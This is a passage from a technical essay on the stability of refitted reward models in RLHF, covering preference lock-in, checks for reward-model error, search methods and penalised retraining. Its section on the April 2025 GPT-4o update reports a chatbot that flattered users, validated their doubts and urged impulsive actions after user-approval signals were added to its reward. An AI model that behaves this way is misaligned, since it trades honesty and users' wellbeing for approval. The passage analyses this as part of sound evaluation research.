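Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, study this kind of lock-in when preferences drift towards whatever a model shows people. In each round, users choose among the model's outputs, and the developer retrains the model on their choices, without a separate reward model. If the model is trained only on these choices, every possible output has its own equilibrium, in which the model produces only that output and users' preferences match it completely. Users then give that output the highest possible score, whichever one it is. An initial advantage can determine which output takes over. In an experiment with an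 image generator, users who at first preferred aeroplanes raised the share of aeroplanes from about 10 per cent to more than 95 per cent in 20 rounds. Users who at first preferred cats drove the same generator towards cats.

Wei and colleagues prove that mixing in enough reference data leaves a single equilibrium that the process reaches from any start. When 90 per cent of the training images came from a balanced reference set, the categories stayed close to equal whichever preference users began with. The theorem does not explain this result, because with the experiment's settings its guarantee holds only if fewer than one training image in ten billion comes from users' choices. Users' preferences also moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the model's output each round, so after 20 rounds the initial preference still made up about 82 per cent of the total. The two runs therefore show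 that the images stayed balanced, but not that the preferences converged. Even when there is a single equilibrium, its content depends on the reference data. Wei and colleagues use this dependence to protect certain categories of image, which the developer has to choose.

A developer could also try to track preferences as they change. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes a model that, without retraining, infers what people want from a few recent choices and how long they took to make them. This would keep the scores current, but the developer would still have to decide which changes in preference the policy should follow.

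### Which targets agree

The prediction-optimal reward model can differ from the other two even when everything else is ideal, because steering the policy towards responses with predictable verdicts lowers prediction error. This advantage disappears if verdicts are equally unpredictable for every response, as when ratings have the same scatter everywhere. Differences in prediction error then come only from misfit, and under ideal conditions the stable model has none, so it is also prediction-optimal.

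In the table, policy value includes the KL penalty except where a row leaves it out.

| Conditions | Stable and value-optimal | Prediction-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal refit, and judges' scores equal true worth | Agree | Can differ from both |
| The same, with equally unpredictable judgements of all responses | Agree | Agrees with both |
| Ideal refit, but policy value leaves out the KL penalty | Can differ, because exaggerated scores can give a better policy | Can differ from both |
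| Quadratic example at η = 18, without an intercept | Differ | Agrees with stable |
| Quadratic example with an intercept and symmetric spread | Agree | Agrees with both |
| Two-response example after the policy drops one response | Several stable models, some of them value-optimal | Agrees with the stable models that give the worse policy |
| Limited or old data | Agree approximately at best | Can differ from both |
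| Judges with a fixed bias | Can differ | Can differ from both |
| Judges whose preferences depend on the policy | Depends on whose judgement counts | Can favour either policy, whatever its worth |

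## What stability tells a developer, and what finding a better reward model costs

Suppose a developer refits a reward model on fresh judgements of the current policy's answers, and the refitted model predicts held-out judgements no better than the old one. The developer has learnt that no reward model of the same class would fit the current outputs noticeably better. A good fit to the current outputs is useful. *Unified Post-Training via On-Policy-Trained Language Model as a Reward Model*, a paper from Meta, reports that training the reward model on the policy's own responses improved results. Lu, Wang and colleagues at Moore Threads AI report that large pipelines typically keep the reward model frozen while the policy trains, so the natural time to check is between training runs.

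But the check covers only one policy's outputs, one class of reward models and one group of judges. A developer needs other evidence to judge whether the policy is good.

### What a passed check leaves open

First, a developer can't tell from stability how large the remaining error is. A stable reward model's loss can still be high, either because people disagree with one another or because every model in the class misses something that affects their preferences. The developer can separate these causes by having two people judge each pair of responses independently. If people prefer the first response with probability p, two judges disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Even a perfect predictor has an average squared error of p(1 − p), half that rate.

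In the example of the reward model that used only length, two judges comparing a long answer with a short one would disagree about 30 per cent of the time, so even a perfect predictor would have a squared error of 0.149. The stable reward model has a squared error of 0.248. About 40 per cent of its error is therefore avoidable in principle, but refitting a model of the same class would not remove any of it. This calculation cannot detect mistakes that the judges share.

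There may also be other stable models. Miller and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a forecaster predicts an outcome as φ times a positive feature x. The forecast is self-fulfilling, so the average outcome becomes φx, and the spread of outcomes grows in proportion to φ. Every permitted φ is stable, but the squared error grows with φ², so only φ = 0 is optimal. A developer who stopped at any other value would pass the stability check without learning how the other values compare.

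A developer also can't tell from the current data what policy a different reward model would have produced. In the quadratic example with η = 18, a developer who compared the stable and value-optimal models by each model's accuracy on its own policy's outputs would pick the stable model, whose policy is much worse.

A reward model's high accuracy on the policy's own outputs is evidence of alignment only if accuracy would usually be lower with a bad policy. But the reward model can be accurate even when the policy is bad, if the policy has stopped producing good responses, if the verdicts on its bad responses are very predictable, or if the judges are biased. Low accuracy is more informative about the reward model, because it shows that something is wrong with the scores or that the verdicts are noisy, but it doesn't show that the policy is bad.

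### Checks that add evidence

A developer can look for other stable models by repeating the whole loop with a different initial policy, different initial weights for the reward model or a different first batch of comparisons. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a problem can have more than one stable point, and in the two-response example the starting point can determine whether the policy settles on A or on B. If the developer found both policies, a few judgements would be enough to choose between them, because people like A so much more.

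Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. If a fifth of possible starting points led to a better reward model, five chosen at random would all miss it 33 per cent of the time. The runs may also share a defect. For example, the reward model that measures only length ends up scoring long answers higher by the same margin wherever it starts. Each run also takes as long as the original loop. Four rounds took Wolf and colleagues about 35 hours per seed with a very small policy.

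A cheaper check is to have people judge responses that the current policy would not give. These can come from the reference policy, from other language models, from people, or from the current policy with instructions to answer differently. The developer then needs two kinds of sample:

- To find overrated responses, generate many varied ones, keep those with the highest reward-model scores, and have people judge them. These are the responses that further optimisation would favour.
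- To find underrated responses, have people judge some of those with low scores. If the reward model predicts 4 per cent approval for A and the true rate is 70 per cent, there is only a 2.7 per cent chance that three people will all reject it.

If 300 random responses from one source contain no serious error, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 per cent of that source's responses have one. This bound doesn't limit the damage from errors, because optimisation can turn a rare response into the policy's usual answer. It also doesn't cover responses that none of the sources would produce.

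The remaining check is to evaluate the policy with something other than the reward model used to train it. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on RLHF describes a version from Anthropic. Researchers split the preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter preference model on each half. They used one model to train the policy and both to score it. If the first model's scores keep rising while the second's stall, the policy is exploiting errors specific to the first.

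How much a second reward model adds depends on where the errors come from. Lambert, crediting John Schulman, lists three sources: the reward model may be unable to represent people's preferences, it may have overfitted its training set, or the policy may have trained too hard against it. A second model trained on other comparisons of the same kind is well suited to catching overfitting. If neither model can represent the preferences, or if the judges were biased, both models are likely to reward the same bad answers. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because the model imitates data that capture people's preferences incompletely. A truly independent evaluation needs different judges or a different kind of evidence.

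### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to ChatGPT shows what can happen when the evaluation isn't independent enough. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, so the account does not isolate the effect of the new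 signal.

The new version's offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and decided that the positive results outweighed the testers' impressions. OpenAI needed two days of monitoring after the full release to establish that something was wrong.

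This case did not test stability. OpenAI did not report refitting a reward model on the new policy's outputs, and it had changed the reward signals rather than repeated the same procedure. It is relevant because the live test relied partly on the same sort of approval that the new signal rewarded. If OpenAI had refitted a reward model to the new version's thumbs-up ratings, those ratings might well have indicated that users wanted more of the same behavior.

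OpenAI's remedies mostly make the evaluation more independent. It added sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an optional early testing phase for some releases, and committed to blocking a launch over qualitative concerns even when live tests look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That changes the standard for a good answer, which refitting on the old ratings would not do. A critical essay, *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, objects that OpenAI never promised to use binary user feedback only for assessment and not as a reward. Ratings that a developer keeps out of training are more useful for evaluation, because the policy hasn't been trained to please the people who give them.

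Errors can outlast the bad reward that caused them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's answers rose 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. A reward signal for the chatbot's optional "Nerdy" personality had accidentally favoured metaphors about such creatures. That personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, the company removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. A developer who fixes a reward model may therefore still have to deal with data that the old one shaped and with a newer chatbot model already in training.

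### Trying other reward models

A developer who suspects that a better reward model exists can search for it, but every candidate needs a policy training run and fresh judgements, and a poor candidate produces a poor policy. Showing that policy only to paid judges protects users, although OpenAI's experience suggests that some faults appear only in wide use.

The simplest approach is derivative-free search, which compares the results of small changes to the reward model. Let u be a random direction of length 1, d the number of parameters and δ a small step. The slope of the induced prediction loss is then approximately

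(d/δ) · average over u of [L(φ + δu, φ + δu) · u]

Directions that raise the loss get more weight, so the average direction points toward higher loss and the developer moves the opposite way. For the coin that follows its forecast, a developer at the stable value of 0.25 could try 0.20 and 0.30. The losses are 0.194 and 0.184, so the bolder forecast is better. The difference is so small that it takes about 3,900 flips under each forecast to place it two standard errors from zero, whereas the stability check took only about 160 flips to reject the optimal forecast.

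The search uses only the final result of each trial, so it works equally well with policy value. In the quadratic example with η = 18, lowering φ from 0.1 to 0.09 improves the answer, while raising it to 0.11 reduces the answer's value from 0.18 to 0.02. The developer learns which way to move φ by training two policies, one better and one much worse.

The method needs many more samples as the number of parameters grows. For a convex problem, Miller and colleagues put the number of samples needed to get within Δ of the optimum at about d²/Δ², where d is the number of parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors. Searching over ten parameters instead of one takes about 100 times as many samples, and a reward model has millions of parameters. A developer could realistically search over only a few settings, such as a cap on scores or a penalty on length. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner warn that if the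 problem isn't convex, local improvements may still end at a poor solution.

Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage alternative, which first estimates how the data respond to the model and then optimises on paper. They assume that an example shifts in proportion to the parameters:

z = z₀ + Mφ

Here z₀ is the example that would arise if φ were zero, and M is an unknown matrix. The developer deploys randomly chosen models, estimates M by least squares, and collects more examples with φ = 0. The developer can then simulate the data that any candidate φ would produce by adding Mφ to those examples, and choose the candidate with the lowest loss on its own simulated data. This method needs about d/Δ samples instead of d²/Δ² when the data have about as many dimensions as the model.

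Miller and colleagues tested the two-stage method and derivative-free search on a simulated bank whose borrowers alter their finances to get loans. A few thousand samples were enough for the two-stage method, while derivative-free search had not fully converged after a million. With very strong feedback (ε = 100), the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, and none of the tuning they tried made derivative-free search work. However, the simulated borrowers followed exactly the linear rule that the two-stage method assumes.

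The quadratic example obeys such a rule too. One training run at φ = 0.1 gives a response of 1.8, so the developer can infer that the response is always 18φ. If the developer knows that the curve U is quadratic, ratings of a few responses then determine it. The developer can now find either target without further training. Maximising worth gives φ = 1/18, and minimising prediction loss gives the stable value 0.1 again (leaving aside φ = 0). Modelling the policy's response reduces the number of training runs, but the developer still has to choose the right objective.

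The exact solution under a KL penalty describes how a language model's responses shift better than a straight line does. It requires no experiments, but real training runs only approximate it. The developer could also imitate a candidate's policy with best-of-N sampling. The resulting policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 nats for N = 1,000, whereas Wolf and colleagues' policies reached about 200. Best-of-N can therefore expose a candidate that fails early in optimisation, but not one that fails only under strong optimisation.

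Bandit methods, which balance trying new options against using the best one so far, can search problems that aren't convex. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, take advantage of the fact that each deployment yields data as well as a loss. From the data that φ induces, the developer can calculate the loss L(φ, φ′) of any other reward model φ′. If φ′ replaced φ, the data would move by at most ε times the distance between them, so

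L(φ′, φ′) ≥ L(φ, φ′) − L_z · ε · ‖φ′ − φ‖

where L_z again limits how fast the loss changes with the data. The developer can discard φ′ without trying it if this lower bound is above the best loss achieved so far. For the coin, a single deployment at 0.25 rules out every forecast parameter below 0.05 or above 0.45, which is 60 per cent of the permitted range.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that after T deployments the method finds a model whose excess loss is at most of the order of

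T^(−1/(d+2)) · (L_z · ε)^(d/(d+2))

again ignoring logarithmic factors. In this formula d is the zooming dimension, which depends on how many models are nearly optimal and is at most the number of parameters. With d = 1, halving the bound takes eight times as many deployments. With d = 10, it takes 4,096 times as many. Zhao makes the same practical objection, that exploring the whole parameter space is often not feasible. Strong optimisation adds another problem, because with an ε of 2,500 the lower bound would be too loose to exclude anything. *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) offers methods that run without any knowledge of the sensitivity, but their guarantees still depend on it.

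These methods are evaluated by regret, the total excess prediction loss of all the models tried, so low regret doesn't guarantee that the developer avoided poor policies. In the two-response example, the steering reward model has the lower loss, so deploying the good policy would add to a bandit algorithm's regret. If the developer measures policy value instead, the methods lose much of their advantage, because judgements of one policy's answers show how well every other reward model would have predicted those judgements, but don't directly show how good the other models' policies would be.

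Regret suits a live product in one respect, because a developer whose users change from month to month may never finish searching for a better reward model. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of algorithms for performative prediction, notes that online methods aim for low regret over time instead of a single final model. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), the stable and optimal models can change over time, so the methods have to track them.

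### Retraining with a penalty

The cheapest proposal keeps ordinary retraining and adds a penalty to each refit. Kabra and Patel (2024), in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, prove that the right penalty can make retraining converge to the optimum. Their theorem covers a single number φ that predicts an outcome

z = μ₀ + μφ + (σ₀ + σφ) · ξ

where ξ is random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. A larger forecast moves the average outcome by μφ and also changes how widely outcomes scatter. The loss is half the squared error, σ₀ and σ are positive, and μ is below 1.

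Plain retraining fits the average outcome and ignores the scatter, so it settles at φ = μ₀/(1 − μ). Its loss there exceeds the optimal loss by a fraction σ²/(1 − μ)². Kabra and Patel add λφ²/2 to the loss at every refit, with

λ = σ(μ₀σ + (1 − μ)σ₀) / (μ₀(1 − μ) − σ₀σ)

Suppose μ₀ = 1, μ = 0.5, σ₀ = 0.2 and σ = 0.5. Plain retraining settles at a forecast of φ = 2, with a loss of 0.72. The formula gives λ = 0.75, and penalised retraining settles at φ = 0.8, with a loss of 0.36. But the average outcome there is 1.4, so the forecast is too low by 0.6. The penalty lowers the loss by steering the outcomes, because a smaller forecast makes them scatter less.

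Kabra and Patel acknowledge that calculating this λ requires a good estimate of the constants in the problem. The formula also needs a condition that their theorem omits. When μ₀ is positive, the penalised loop can settle at the optimum only if μ₀(1 − μ) exceeds σ₀σ. They leave classification losses, including the Bradley–Terry loss, as an open question. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which penalty a reward model would need.

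A different penalty handles random error. If every refit uses the same number of samples, plain retraining never converges, because each new batch moves the model a little. With μ = 0.5, noise of standard deviation 1 and 100 samples per round, φ's typical distance from the stable value stays at 0.12 however many rounds the developer runs. Penalising the squared distance from the previous model, more heavily each round, makes the loop converge. This penalty vanishes when the model stops changing, so the loop ends at the stable model instead of the optimal one.

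A penalty can also aim at policy value. In the quadratic example with η = 18, let each refit minimise

(φ′a − U(a))² + 8φ′²

Refitting now leaves the value-optimal φ of 1/18 unchanged. Its policy gives the response 1, worth 0.5, and the best penalised fit is 0.5/(1 + 8) = 1/18. A developer who starts at 0.06 gets 0.0585, then 0.0577, and approaches 1/18. But one who starts at the stable model, 0.1, gets 0.029, 0.024 and 0.018, and the sequence falls towards zero. At zero, the policy gives the reference response and all the benefit of training is lost. Choosing the number 8 also required knowing the worth curve, which is what the developer was trying to learn.
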